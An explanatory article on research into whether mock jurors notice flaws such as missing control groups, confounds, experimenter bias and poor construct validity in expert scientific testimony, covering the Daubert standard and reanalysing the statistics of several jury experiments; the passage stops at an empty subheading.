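# Whether jurors detect methodological flaws in scientific studies presented as evidence

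## Why jurors have to judge scientific studies, and how researchers test them

Expert witnesses in American courts often base their testimony on scientific studies, and jurors have to decide how much those studies prove. In one case that psychologists have used repeatedly in their research, a plaintiff sues over a hostile work environment and calls a social psychologist to testify. The psychologist describes an experiment she ran to find out how sexual material affects the way men treat women at work. She randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman on the research team then interviewed each man without knowing which kind he had seen.

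The case is fictional, but real jurors face the same problem. They cannot rerun the experiment or look through the data, so they rely on the expert's description, whatever the lawyers add to it, and their own sense of what makes a comparison fair. Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist who has worked with the case for much of her career, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* how she came to study whether judges, lawyers and jurors can evaluate such evidence. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave a version of the trial to 248 adults eligible for jury service.

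Some psychologists who testify summarise existing research that bears on an issue in the case, such as what leads eyewitnesses to pick the wrong person from a lineup. Others collect data for the case itself. Austin's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, gives the example of an expert who runs an experiment to find out whether a particular lineup steered witnesses towards the suspect. A clinical psychologist may instead assess one person, for instance by testing a defendant's intelligence.

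Testimony of this kind affects verdicts, at least in simulated trials. Mock jurors (research participants who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict) convicted less often when an expert had explained the conditions under which eyewitnesses make mistakes. They were more willing to accept a plea of self-defence from a woman who had killed a violent partner when an expert had explained how battered women see their chances of leaving. By the early 1990s, Kovera thought researchers had settled whether psychological testimony influences jurors. It was still unclear whether it *should* influence them, given the quality of the science behind it, and a 1993 Supreme Court decision made that question urgent.

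### How a study gets to the jury

Before jurors hear about a study, a judge decides whether to admit it. Federal courts take their rules for that decision from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), and many states have since adopted similar rules. Two children with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, and their parents had sued the drug company, blaming Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients and reported that none had found the drug to cause malformations. The families responded with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, on similarities between Bendectin's chemical structure and that of other drugs, and on a new analysis of the published human data.

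The lower courts ruled for the company without a trial. They applied a test from 1923, *Frye v. United States*, under which a court admitted a scientific technique only if the technique had won general acceptance in its field. The families' reanalysis failed because nobody had published or peer-reviewed it. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress passed in 1975, had replaced the *Frye* test, and it sent the case back. Under the Rules, the trial judge has to make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable before the jury hears it. Lawyers call this duty gatekeeping. The Court suggested four factors to help judges with it:

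- whether anyone can test the theory, and so could show it to be wrong if it is wrong (falsifiability), and whether anyone has done so;
- how often the technique gives a wrong answer (its error rate);
- whether the work has gone through peer review and publication;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The justices did not mean the list to be complete, and they told judges to evaluate an expert's methods rather than the conclusions. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, scientific or not.

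None of the four factors concerns comparison groups, so an experiment can test a falsifiable theory and appear in a respected journal without having a comparison group. To catch that flaw, a judge has to look beyond the factors and decide whether the reasoning and method behind the testimony are scientifically valid, which the Court also asked judges to do. The Court said it was confident that federal judges could do this, but Kovera and McAuliff, in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), found that judges were no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one.

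The Court still expected judges to admit some weak science. For this "shaky but admissible evidence", the justices relied on three safeguards that trials already had. The other side can cross-examine the expert and present contrary evidence, which may include its own expert's testimony. The judge also instructs the jury on the burden of proof, meaning which side has to prove its case and how firmly.

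All of these safeguards depend on the jurors. A lawyer may point out that the advertisement experiment had no comparison group, and a rival expert may explain why that matters, but jurors still have to understand the criticism and give the study less weight. If they could see the flaw unaided, a judge who mistakenly admitted the study would do limited harm. Otherwise, a good deal depends on how well the safeguards help them understand it.

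### Five ways a study can go wrong

Researchers who test jurors have concentrated on five flaws, all of which have everyday counterparts.

- Missing control group: the study lacks a comparison group that does not receive the treatment. A man takes a cold remedy, feels better within the week and credits the remedy, though most colds would have cleared up by then anyway.
- Confound: the groups differ in a second way, which could itself explain the result. A gardener fertilises the tomatoes on the sunny side of the house, leaves the ones in the shade alone, and concludes that the fertiliser works.
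- Experimenter bias: a researcher who knows the prediction, or knows who received which treatment, may influence the result. A cook asks her guests which of two soups they prefer, and beams as she serves her own.
- Low measurement reliability: the measure gives inconsistent scores. A kitchen scale shows 480 grams for a bag of flour, then 530, then 450.
- Poor construct validity: the measure does not capture the thing it claims to measure. Someone counts the books on a friend's shelves to find out how much the friend reads.

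A missing control group, a confound and experimenter bias all weaken a study's internal validity, which is how far its design supports the claim that one thing caused another. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez introduced each flaw through small changes to the advertisement experiment. In one version, the psychologist showed every man the sexualised advertisements. Without a comparison group of men who saw ordinary advertisements, nobody can tell whether the sexualised ones changed the participants' behaviour.

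Another version had two interviewers, one for the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and one for the men who had seen ordinary ones. If the two groups then behaved differently, the cause might be the advertisements or a difference between the interviewers, such as one being friendlier. The version with experimenter bias again used a single interviewer, but she knew which advertisements each man had seen. She might then unintentionally treat the men differently and draw out the behaviour that the psychologist had predicted.

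Low measurement reliability and poor construct validity are faults of the measuring instrument, and they can spoil a study even if it has a proper control group and a blinded interviewer. Austin built a trial around an intelligence test and gave participants three standard figures for the test's consistency. Test-retest reliability is high when people get similar scores if they take the test again. Inter-observer reliability is high when different examiners give the same person similar scores. Internal consistency is high when answers to questions that target the same ability agree with one another. A test could do well on all three and still have poor construct validity, for example if it was meant to measure intelligence but mostly measured how many unusual words a pupil had met at school.

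### Two meanings of "reliable"

What courts call reliability is closer to what scientists call validity. Psychologists call a test reliable if its scores are consistent. The Supreme Court requires testimony to be reliable in the sense of being trustworthy enough to admit, which for scientific evidence depends on whether the method is valid.

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy, for example, has perfect measurement reliability because it gives the same reading every time, but its legal reliability as proof of what somebody weighs is very poor.

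The two meanings of "reliable" can easily be confused in a courtroom. An expert may truthfully call a test "highly reliable", meaning consistent, and jurors may think she means that it gives the right answer. Researchers sometimes use the word in other ways too. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) asked participants how confident they were in a study's findings. They had planned to call this "credibility" but called it "reliability" in the published article, although it is different from both consistency of scores and fitness for admission as evidence. It therefore helps to check how the question was worded when mock jurors rate a study as reliable.

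### The standard experiment

It is hard to learn from real trials whether jurors notice a flaw in a study, because a jury hears only one version of the study and no court will repeat the trial with, say, a control group added to the study to see whether the verdict changes. *Individual versus group decision making*, a mock-jury experiment on how people evaluate expert testimony, similarly justifies simulation on the grounds that actual juries are very hard to study, particularly when the question requires strict experimental control.

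Psychologists therefore write the trial themselves. They present the case as a written summary or a video and vary only the passage in which the expert describes her study. In one version the study is sound, and in each of the others it has a flaw. They then recruit mock jurors and randomly assign each of them to one version.

Participants come to the experiment with different opinions about harassment claims, lawsuits and psychologists, and random assignment spreads those opinions roughly evenly across the groups. If the people who heard about the sound study then rate it clearly higher than the others rate the flawed one, the flaw is the most plausible reason. Larger groups make it possible to detect smaller differences. The advertisement experiment had 248 participants, or about 62 for each of the four versions if the groups were equal in size.

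After the trial, the mock jurors give a verdict and complete a questionnaire rating the quality of the study and the credibility of the expert, typically on numbered scales from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Many experiments add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the feature that the experimenter varied, such as whether the interviewer knew what each man had seen. Researchers report the ratings and the verdicts separately because a flaw may lower jurors' ratings of the study without changing their verdict.

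Each mock juror in such an experiment sees only one version of the study and is not asked to look for mistakes. Researchers measure the effect of a flaw by comparing groups of jurors who saw different versions. Spotting the flaw may therefore be harder than it seems. A juror who hears only about men who saw sexualised advertisements has to notice that the study lacks a comparison group, without a sound version to compare it with.

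Researchers often vary other parts of the trial as well as the study. Austin showed mock jurors a video of a civil trial involving an intelligence test. She varied whether the test's measurement reliability was high or moderate, whether experimenter bias threatened its validity, and whether the cross-examination explained its flaws. Combining these variations lets researchers test whether one changes the effect of another, in this case whether informed questioning widens the gap between jurors' ratings of a good test and a poor one.

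Wiechert and colleagues departed further from the usual design. Their participants, some with doctorates and some without, read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a study on false memory that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. The researchers varied signs of quality rather than inserting flaws of the kinds listed above: whether the study had about 10 participants or about 1,000, whether the summary said the study's plan was registered in advance, and whether it was a first study, a replication or a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). Each person judged four or six cases, and rated both the finding and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales. Participants who had just read about a study of 10 people could compare it with one of 1,000, which probably made the difference easier to notice than it would be for a juror who hears of a single study.

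Whatever the format, a mock juror's verdict has no legal or financial consequences for the parties. Many experiments also leave out deliberation, and Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that their short written cases also lacked argument between opposing lawyers. Some researchers make their experiments more like real trials. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors reached decisions in groups as well as alone, under a state's actual jury instructions, and lawyers checked the materials for realism.

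## What it means to detect a flaw

A juror can notice a detail about a study without seeing that it is a problem, and she can see the problem without changing her verdict. When researchers report that jurors did or did not "detect" a flaw, it matters which of these they measured. Suppose an expert mentions in passing that the assistant who interviewed the people in his study knew what result he expected. Before that detail can affect the trial as it should, a juror has to do four things:

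1. Register the feature: she takes in, and remembers, that the assistant knew the prediction.
2. Recognise it as a flaw: she realises that an interviewer who knows the prediction may steer people towards it.
3. Rate the study lower than she would have rated the same study with an uninformed assistant.
4. Let that lower rating change her verdict, or at least her belief about what happened.

Experimenters can use a manipulation check to test whether jurors registered the feature, a questionnaire to collect their ratings, and a verdict form to record their verdicts. It is harder to observe whether jurors recognized the feature as a flaw. Asking them whether they see anything wrong with the study would prompt them to look for a flaw. Experimenters can instead infer recognition from the ratings, but a juror may rate a study lower for an unrelated reason, or may spot the flaw and think it too minor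 to matter.

Research on eyewitnesses has shown how separate these steps can be. Cutler, Penrod and Dexter (1989), in *Eyewitness, The Expert Psychologist, and The Jury*, showed students a videotaped robbery trial in which the main evidence was a witness's identification of the defendant. In some versions, the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, two weeks passed before the lineup, and the police gave the witness suggestive instructions. In others, the conditions were much better. The researchers separately tested what the 538 students remembered, what they knew about the effects of such conditions, what they concluded about the witness, and how they decided the case.

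Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, report results as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). They treat a *d* of 0.3 as worth noting. The students remembered the evidence well and knew that most of the conditions mattered. Their ratings of how the disguise had affected the identification differed by 2.30 between the good and poor versions, and their ratings of the lineup instructions differed by 1.70. Their ratings of the weapon differed by only 0.13. But among students who heard no expert, the conditions made no difference to how credible they found the witness (−0.01) and little difference to their verdicts (0.20).

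Penrod and Cutler concluded that jurors have trouble integrating what they know into their judgments. They argued that if jurors could do this, the effects would stay about the same size from one stage to the next. That standard seems too strict, because a verdict, unlike an answer to a question about lineup instructions, also depends on the other evidence and on how sure each juror needs to be. The effect would probably shrink even among ideal jurors. The lack of any effect on the witness's credibility is harder to justify, because the conditions bear directly on whether to believe her.

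*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports a similar gap. Participants rated expert testimony based on research evidence as stronger than testimony about "child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome", a clinical account of how abused children behave, and rated the syndrome testimony above a control version. Their verdicts did not consistently differ in proportion to these ratings.

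### Sensitivity and scepticism

Jurors may rate a flawed study poorly because they noticed the flaw or because they think poorly of expert studies in general. To tell which, a researcher also needs to know how jurors rate a sound study. Suppose a judge gives one group of mock jurors a warning about scientific evidence, a second group a different warning, and a third group no warning. Half of each group then hears about a sound study and half about a flawed one. The ratings in this table are invented.

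| Average quality rating out of 7 | Sound study | Flawed study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Warning A | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Warning B | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Warning A produces a scepticism effect, in which jurors rate every study a point lower but are no better at telling good work from bad. Warning B produces sensitivity, because jurors lower their rating of only the flawed study. Both warnings lower the flawed study's rating to 3.8, so a researcher who had tested only that study would think they worked equally well. The difference matters to a party whose expert has done the work properly, because under Warning A that party's study loses as many points as a flawed one.

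Penrod and Cutler found this problem in much of the earlier research on eyewitness experts. Several experiments in which expert testimony reduced convictions had not varied how good a view the witness had or how fairly the police ran the lineup, so it was unclear whether the expert had taught jurors to spot weak identifications or had just made them doubt all identifications.

Later experiments that varied both the guidance jurors received and the quality of the eyewitness evidence often found that guidance made jurors more sceptical. In one that Penrod and Cutler describe, 57% of mock jurors convicted when they heard no expert, against 30% when a court-appointed expert testified about eyewitness memory. The jurors who heard the expert took no more account of the witnessing conditions than the others did. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction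 Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, found the same with a judge's instruction. Their 335 mock jurors watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a weak or a strong identification. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high under a standard instruction as under New Jersey's new one, which warned jurors about the frailties of memory. But the new instruction did not make jurors better at distinguishing the weak identification from the strong one.

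The review *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a count of pre-1995 experiments on eyewitness experts. Expert testimony increased scepticism in 10 of the 12 experiments. Eight of the 12 allowed a test of sensitivity, which improved in only two. Scepticism could correct jurors who believe witnesses too readily, though Penrod and Cutler note that scholars still disagree about whether it is desirable. Scepticism alone is not detection, because a drop in a flawed study's ratings counts as detection only if a sound study's ratings do not drop by the same amount.

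### A study of children's memory with three possible flaws

In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) compared a sound study with flawed versions of it in a criminal case. They recruited 223 jury-eligible people in southern California. Each participant, working alone, read a 16-page trial summary in which a ten-year-old girl accuses her stepfather of sexual abuse and he denies it. A police officer who interviewed the girl admits having no special training in such interviews.

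The defence calls a cognitive psychologist who studies suggestibility, meaning how easily questions can distort what a witness reports. In his latest study, a medical student gave 200 ten-year-olds a health check, which included measuring their pulse, temperature and spinal curvature. The psychologist chose these tasks because, like abuse, they can involve an adult touching a child or asking the child to remove clothes. A research assistant posing as a nurse later questioned the children about the check. The psychologist tells the court that the transcript of the officer's interview contains suggestive questions like those in his research.

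In the valid version of the study, the assistant asked half the children neutral questions and the other half misleading ones. Both sets covered central details, such as what the medical student did, and peripheral details, such as the look of the room, in equal numbers. The assistant did not know the purpose of the study or its predicted result. McAuliff and Duckworth then built in one flaw at a time:

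- Missing control group: the assistant asked every child misleading questions, so no children answered neutral ones for comparison.
- Confound: the neutral questions covered only central details, and the misleading questions covered only peripheral ones, which children may remember less well anyway.
- Experimenter bias: the assistant learned the purpose of the study and the predicted findings before she interviewed anyone.

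They also varied whether a journal had published the study, which affected only how guilty the defendant seemed when the control group was missing. After reading the summary, participants gave a verdict and rated the expert's evidence from 1 to 7 on four statements: that the research was valid, was reliable, rested on good scientific principles, and used appropriate measures of suggestibility. McAuliff and Duckworth averaged the four answers into one quality rating. Each manipulation check offered two answers, and the table shows the percentage of people who chose the correct one after reading each flawed version.

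| Version of the study | Correct on the check | Mean quality rating (standard deviation) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | – | 4.85 (1.03) | 65% |
| Missing control group | 93% | 3.77 (1.43) | 73% |
| Confound | 86% | 4.28 (1.41) | 55% |
| Experimenter bias | 90% | 4.32 (1.23) | 67% |

Most participants noticed the features. Each check had only two answers, so some people will have guessed correctly. If everyone who did not know guessed at random, about 86% knew about the missing control group, 72% about the confound and 80% about the informed assistant. McAuliff and Duckworth repeated their analysis with only the people who had passed the checks and found the same pattern, so poor attention to the testimony does not explain the results. Participants could reread the testimony, which gave them an advantage over real jurors in noticing the features.

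Participants could pass a check without recognising the flaw. In the confound version, they had to say whether only the children in the suggestive interview had answered questions about peripheral details, which they could do correctly without considering why that might matter. None of the checks required them to say whether the design was a problem.

Jurors rated the study without a control group more than a point lower in quality than the valid study. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the flaw had no effect on ratings. This is good evidence that the flaw lowered the ratings, but jurors may not have noticed that a comparison group was missing. A study in which a pretend nurse misleads every child may seem slanted even to people who have never thought about control groups. The versions with a confound and with experimenter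 bias also received lower ratings than the valid study, but those differences were not significant. Verdicts did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

McAuliff and Duckworth also asked about the girl's credibility and the quality of the police interview, and neither rating differed significantly across the versions. They found this reassuring because the girl's and the officer's testimony was identical in every version, so a difference would have suggested that doubts about the expert were affecting how jurors judged other witnesses. But the expert had linked his research to the officer's questions, so a careful juror might well have trusted the interview less after hearing the valid study than after hearing the one without a control group. The similar ratings could therefore mean that jurors judged each witness separately, or that they did not use the study at all. A version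 of the trial without an expert would have helped to settle this by showing whether his testimony affected anything.

### Whether jurors are insensitive to the other two flaws

McAuliff and Duckworth conclude that jurors can detect a missing control group but are "insensitive" to a confound and to experimenter bias. McAuliff and colleagues had found the same pattern with the advertisement experiment. The ratings in the table do not support such a sharp division. The calculations below are this reference's own, based on the published means, standard deviations and group sizes.

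The standard deviation within the four groups averages about 1.29 points. The missing control group lowered ratings by 0.84 standard deviations, the confound by 0.44 and experimenter bias by 0.41. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the valid version gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a flawed version about 72% of the time when the flaw is a missing control group, about 62% when it is the confound and about 61% when it is experimenter bias. If a flaw made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

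To test whether such a drop could be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error, the amount by which a difference of this kind typically varies from one sample to the next. The result, called *t*, depends partly on group sizes. Here, 59 people read the version without a control group and 58 read each of the other flawed versions, which leaves 48 for the valid one. This gives a *t* of about 4.3 for the missing control group, 2.3 for the confound and 2.1 for experimenter bias.

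For a single comparison, a *t* of about 2 is enough for significance, and all three drops would meet that threshold. But four versions make six possible pairs, and testing all six at the usual 5% level gives roughly a one in five chance of at least one false positive. McAuliff and Duckworth corrected for this with Tukey's test, a standard method that raises the required *t* to about 2.6. Even a gentler correction, for only the three comparisons with the valid study, would require about 2.4. Correcting was reasonable, and by that standard neither of the smaller drops is established, though narrowly missing a demanding threshold does not show that there was no drop.

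With the same correction, plausible values for the true effect of the confound range from a rise of 0.1 points to a drop of 1.2, and the range for experimenter bias is almost identical. Both ranges include zero as well as the drop of 1.08 that McAuliff and Duckworth observed for the missing control group.

The claim that jurors are sensitive to one flaw but not to another implies that they respond to the two differently. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes the very common mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. McAuliff and Duckworth did compare the flawed versions with each other, and neither the confound nor experimenter bias differed significantly from the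 missing control group. The same test that found no detection of the confound also found no evidence that jurors treated it differently from the missing control group, which they did detect.

McAuliff and Duckworth anticipated the objection that their experiment was too small. They replied that it had detected an effect for the missing control group, so the sample and the questions must have been good enough. But this reply is strong only if the other effects were expected to be equally large, because an experiment that detects a drop of 0.84 standard deviations can easily miss one half that size.

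They also calculated that their experiment had a power of .88 to detect a medium-sized effect, meaning an 88% chance of a significant result if an effect of that size exists. That figure matches the power of the overall test, which checks whether the four versions differ at all. The overall test was significant, but it cannot show which versions differ. For a comparison of two versions, such as valid against confound, a medium effect is conventionally a difference of half a standard deviation. With groups of 48 and 58 and the corrected threshold, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the true drop was the 0.44 they observed for the confound, the chance was a little over a third.

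Low power is especially awkward here because the researchers predicted that two of the flaws, the confound and experimenter bias, would not affect ratings. They wrote that finding no difference from the valid version would support their hypothesis. A small sample usually makes it harder to confirm a prediction, but it has the opposite effect when the prediction is no difference. To show that jurors are insensitive to a flaw, an experiment would have to rule out any drop in ratings large enough to matter, and researchers would have to decide beforehand how large that is.

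The questionnaire may also have made the smaller drops harder to find. A juror who fully understood the confound could still agree that the study used appropriate measures of suggestibility, because the measures were sound, and she might call the study "reliable" in the everyday sense that the researchers had been careful. Averaging those answers with her rating of the study's validity would reduce the flaw's effect on her overall score.

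The most defensible reading is that jurors marked the study down for lacking a control group, and may have marked it down about half as much for a confound or for experimenter bias. McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that confounds and experimenter bias are inherently harder for lay people to understand. That would explain a smaller drop as well as it would explain no drop, for instance if only a minority of jurors saw the problem. A smaller drop could also be reasonable for experimenter bias, because an assistant who knows the prediction may still stick to her script without influencing the children, whereas a study with no control group certainly has nothing to compare its results with.

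### How far a verdict should move

Not even the missing control group changed the verdicts significantly. Working out how much such a flaw ought to change a well-informed juror's verdict would help show whether jurors ignored what they had noticed.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a flaw should change a juror's belief. The juror starts with certain odds that the defendant is guilty and multiplies them by a number that reflects how strongly the new evidence points toward guilt or innocence. Suppose the rest of the evidence leaves her with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of 75%. A sound defence study that halves the odds would lower them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the study is so flawed that it provides no evidence either way, she should stay at 75%. So even a flaw that makes this study worthless should change her belief by only 15 percentage points. A flaw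 that only weakens the study should change it less.

Her verdict may not change. Jurors in a criminal trial have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and if this juror takes that to mean 90%, she acquits at both 75% and 60%. With that threshold, halving the odds changes the verdict only of jurors whose belief would otherwise lie between 90% and about 95%. How many jurors fall in that range depends on the rest of the case. A jury pool could therefore respond to the flaw exactly as it should and still return almost the same proportion of guilty verdicts.

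Suppose, more generously, that the full 15 points did show up in the verdicts, so that 75% of jurors convict after a worthless defence study and 60% after a sound one. With about 55 people in each group, roughly as many as McAuliff and Duckworth had, an experiment would produce a significant difference only about 40% of the time, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Most such experiments would therefore appear to show that the flaw had no effect on verdicts.

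The verdicts in their experiment are consistent with a wide range of effects. Conviction was 8 points more common when the control group was missing than when the study was valid, as expected if jurors detected a flaw in defence evidence. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from 10 points lower to 26 points higher. For experimenter bias, the range is about 16 points lower to 20 higher. There is less sign that jurors detected the confound. Conviction was 10 points less common than with the valid study, and the range of about 29 points lower to 9 higher makes a rise of 15 points seem unlikely.

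A scale can pick up changes in belief that are too small to alter a verdict. McAuliff and Duckworth also asked jurors to rate how guilty the defendant seemed, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.92 with the valid study, 5.51 with the missing control group, 5.04 with the confound and 5.27 with experimenter bias. Ratings were higher with all three flaws than with the valid study, as they should be, but the differences were again too small to rule out chance. The researchers caution that the effects they did find were fairly small, and that they cannot say whether such effects would matter in a real trial. An experiment would need about 150 people in each group, or about 600 for four versions of the study, to have an 80% chance of finding a 15-percentage-point gap in verdicts between two versions.

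## Which flaws jurors catch

McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors gave clearly lower ratings only to the study without a control group. But they all read about the same criminal case, in which the defence called the expert. Researchers have also tested the same three flaws in a civil case in which the plaintiff called the expert, and have tested whether jurors notice faults in a measuring instrument.

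### Missing control groups

McAuliff's 2000 doctoral dissertation, *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence*, reports two experiments with people who had turned up for jury duty in South Florida. They read a 15-page summary of the hostile work environment case. In one experiment, 162 jurors read about either a sound study or one that lacked a proper control group. McAuliff also varied whether a journal had published the study and whether its participants were college students or employees of a trucking company.

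He was mainly interested in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the study had a control group, jurors who scored high rated the evidence more favourably and found the defendant liable more often. Jurors who scored low did not distinguish between studies with and without a control group. McAuliff and Kovera published an article in 2008 with the same title, design and result, almost certainly about the same experiment, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

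McAuliff explains the result with a theory of persuasion that distinguishes systematic processing, in which people examine an argument's content, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on a shortcut, such as whether other scientists accept the research. People process an argument systematically only if they are both motivated and able to. Need for cognition measures motivation, so jurors who scored low may have been able to see why a comparison group matters but not given the study enough thought to do so.

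The experiment was small for a finding of this kind. If half the jurors counted as high in need for cognition, only about 40 of them read each version. With groups that size, a difference in verdicts has to be around 20 percentage points to reach significance. When only large differences can reach significance, those that do are often overestimates, so the true effect on these jurors' verdicts may well be smaller than the one McAuliff observed. The result for the other jurors is uncertain too. If the lack of a control group had lowered their ratings by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

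McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested 248 jury-eligible adults using the advertisement study. They found that jurors in general, not just those who enjoy thinking hard, rated the evidence lower and the expert as less credible when the control group was missing. Verdicts did not differ, but with about 62 people reading each version, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points would not have been significant even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

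A lower average is compatible with McAuliff's finding, because it could come entirely from jurors high in need for cognition. That explanation fits McAuliff and Duckworth's results less well, because their average drop was 0.84 standard deviations. If half the jurors had produced all of it, they would have had to lower their ratings by about 1.7 standard deviations. One change in a study is unlikely to have such a large effect, so at least in that case, some jurors lower in need for cognition probably reduced their ratings too.

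The experiments cover a plaintiff's expert in a civil trial and a defence expert in a criminal one, so the lower ratings are unlikely to reflect only suspicion of plaintiffs' experts or of psychologists who help the defence in abuse cases. Jurors may still have been responding to how scientific the studies seemed rather than to the missing comparison. The sound study in the harassment case randomly assigned men to two groups, which seems more scientific than showing everyone the same advertisements. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing a study that randomly assigns men to see sexualised advertisements either on paper or on a screen. It would seem as elaborate as the sound study but would still lack a group that saw ordinary advertisements. If jurors rated the two studies equally highly, they would seem to value the appearance of a comparison more than its purpose.

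Jurors often give less credit to a study without a control group, but only McAuliff's jurors who were high in need for cognition also changed their verdicts. Kovera's overview of this research for the Association for Psychological Science is bleaker. She writes that jurors failed to recognise missing control groups, confounds and experimenter bias, and cites the 2008 article and the experiment with 248 adults. The original findings are the better guide, since both works report more favourable results for missing control groups: some jurors responded in one, and average ratings fell in the other. Kovera herself described mock jurors as sensitive to missing control groups in a 2019 article with Jacqueline Austin Chorn, which Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises.

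That exception could matter in real juries. If half of all jurors are high in need for cognition by McAuliff's definition, a randomly chosen jury of twelve will almost always include several who could point out the flaw to the others.

### Confounds and experimenter bias

A confound is harder to spot than a missing control group because a confounded study still has a comparison group. In the advertisement study, the confound came from giving each group of men its own interviewer. Suppose the men who saw sexualised advertisements made, on average, two more suggestive remarks per interview. The advertisements might have caused the difference, but the psychologist would have found the same difference if that group's interviewer had been chattier and had drawn two more such remarks from men whatever they had seen.

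Even careful recording of the remarks cannot separate those two explanations. The psychologist would have needed to have each woman interview half the men from each group, so that any difference between the women affected both groups equally. To notice the flaw, a juror has to think of an explanation that no one mentioned in the testimony and check whether the design rules it out, and using two interviewers may even make the study sound more thorough.

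Jurors may also miss experimenter bias because an interviewer who knows what each man in the study has seen can seem well prepared, just as people usually prefer a doctor who has read the notes before the appointment. To spot the flaw, a juror needs to know, or work out, that such an interviewer may influence the men without meaning to.

McAuliff and colleagues found no significant difference between the sound study and either of these flawed versions in verdicts or in ratings of the evidence or the expert. They took this to mean that jurors may be sensitive to basic threats to internal validity but not to more complex ones. As in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, they could have missed a modest drop in ratings. With 62 people in each group and a correction for comparing all four versions, a drop had to be nearly half a standard deviation to reach significance. The drops that McAuliff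 and Duckworth observed for these two flaws would have been slightly too small.

McAuliff's dissertation offers better evidence that jurors miss these flaws. In his other experiment, 252 people called for jury duty read the harassment case with a study that was sound, contained a confound or allowed experimenter bias. Jurors did not respond to the differences between the versions. With only three versions, about 84 people read each one if the groups were equal. If a confound lowered ratings by 0.44 standard deviations, as in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, he would have had roughly a 70% to 80% chance of detecting the effect, depending on how strictly he corrected for multiple comparisons.

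If the confound had that effect in all three experiments, the chance that it would go undetected in every one would be only about one in ten. Jurors' usual response to a confound is therefore probably weaker than McAuliff and Duckworth's figures alone suggest, and the same reasoning applies to experimenter bias. The cases differ, however, because the confound in the abuse trial lay in the questions the children answered. Jurors may find it easier to notice that questions differ in difficulty than to wonder about two interviewers' personalities.

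Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys hard thinking, did not seem to help jurors catch these flaws. McAuliff used the same case, kind of jurors and questionnaire in both his experiments, and need for cognition affected whether jurors caught the missing control group but not whether they caught the confound or the bias. High scorers were paying some attention to the study, since they rated the expert as more credible and trustworthy than low scorers did when its participants were trucking employees. They may have been thinking about who took part rather than how the interviews worked. This fits the theory's distinction between motivation and ability, since motivation is of limited use to a juror who does not know what to look for.

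In both experiments, jurors who rated the study more highly were also more likely to find for the plaintiff. Their opinion of the study may have influenced their verdict, or jurors who already believed the plaintiff may have thought well of any study that supported her. Random assignment does not show which explanation is right, because McAuliff assigned only the versions of the study, not the jurors' opinions of it.

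### Measures that miss their target

The psychologist in the harassment case wants to know whether sexualised material leads men to treat women badly at work, but she has to record observable behaviour. Suppose she counts how often each man looks at the interviewer. He might look more often because he sees the interviewer as a sexual object, or because he is listening closely. If listening explains most of the looking, the count has poor construct validity.

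Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, in *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (1999), varied the construct validity of the expert's research in a hostile work environment case. They also varied two features that jurors might use as shortcuts: whether the field generally accepted the research, and whether its people and setting resembled those in the real world (ecological validity). These two features affected how valid jurors thought the testimony was, but construct validity did not, and cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to it.

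Unlike McAuliff and Duckworth, they included a version of the trial with no expert. Men who heard the expert were more likely to find the workplace hostile, while women's decisions about liability were the same with or without her. Missing the flaw in construct validity is therefore more worrying among the men, because testimony they could not evaluate influenced their decisions. Even if the women had missed the flaw completely, it would have made little difference to the verdict.

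Using ecological validity as a shortcut is not necessarily a mistake, since results from a workplace usually apply better to other workplaces than results from a university laboratory do. But realism does not make a poor measure valid. If counting glances does not measure how men treat women, studying truck drivers instead of students will not fix that.

Construct validity may be especially difficult for jurors to assess because they have to know something about the subject as well as about research. Anyone who understands the purpose of a control group can ask whether a study has one, whatever its subject. But jurors need some idea of what else glances might mean to judge whether a count of glances measures harassment, and the expert is usually the only person in the courtroom who has studied the question.

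### Inconsistent tests and testers with expectations

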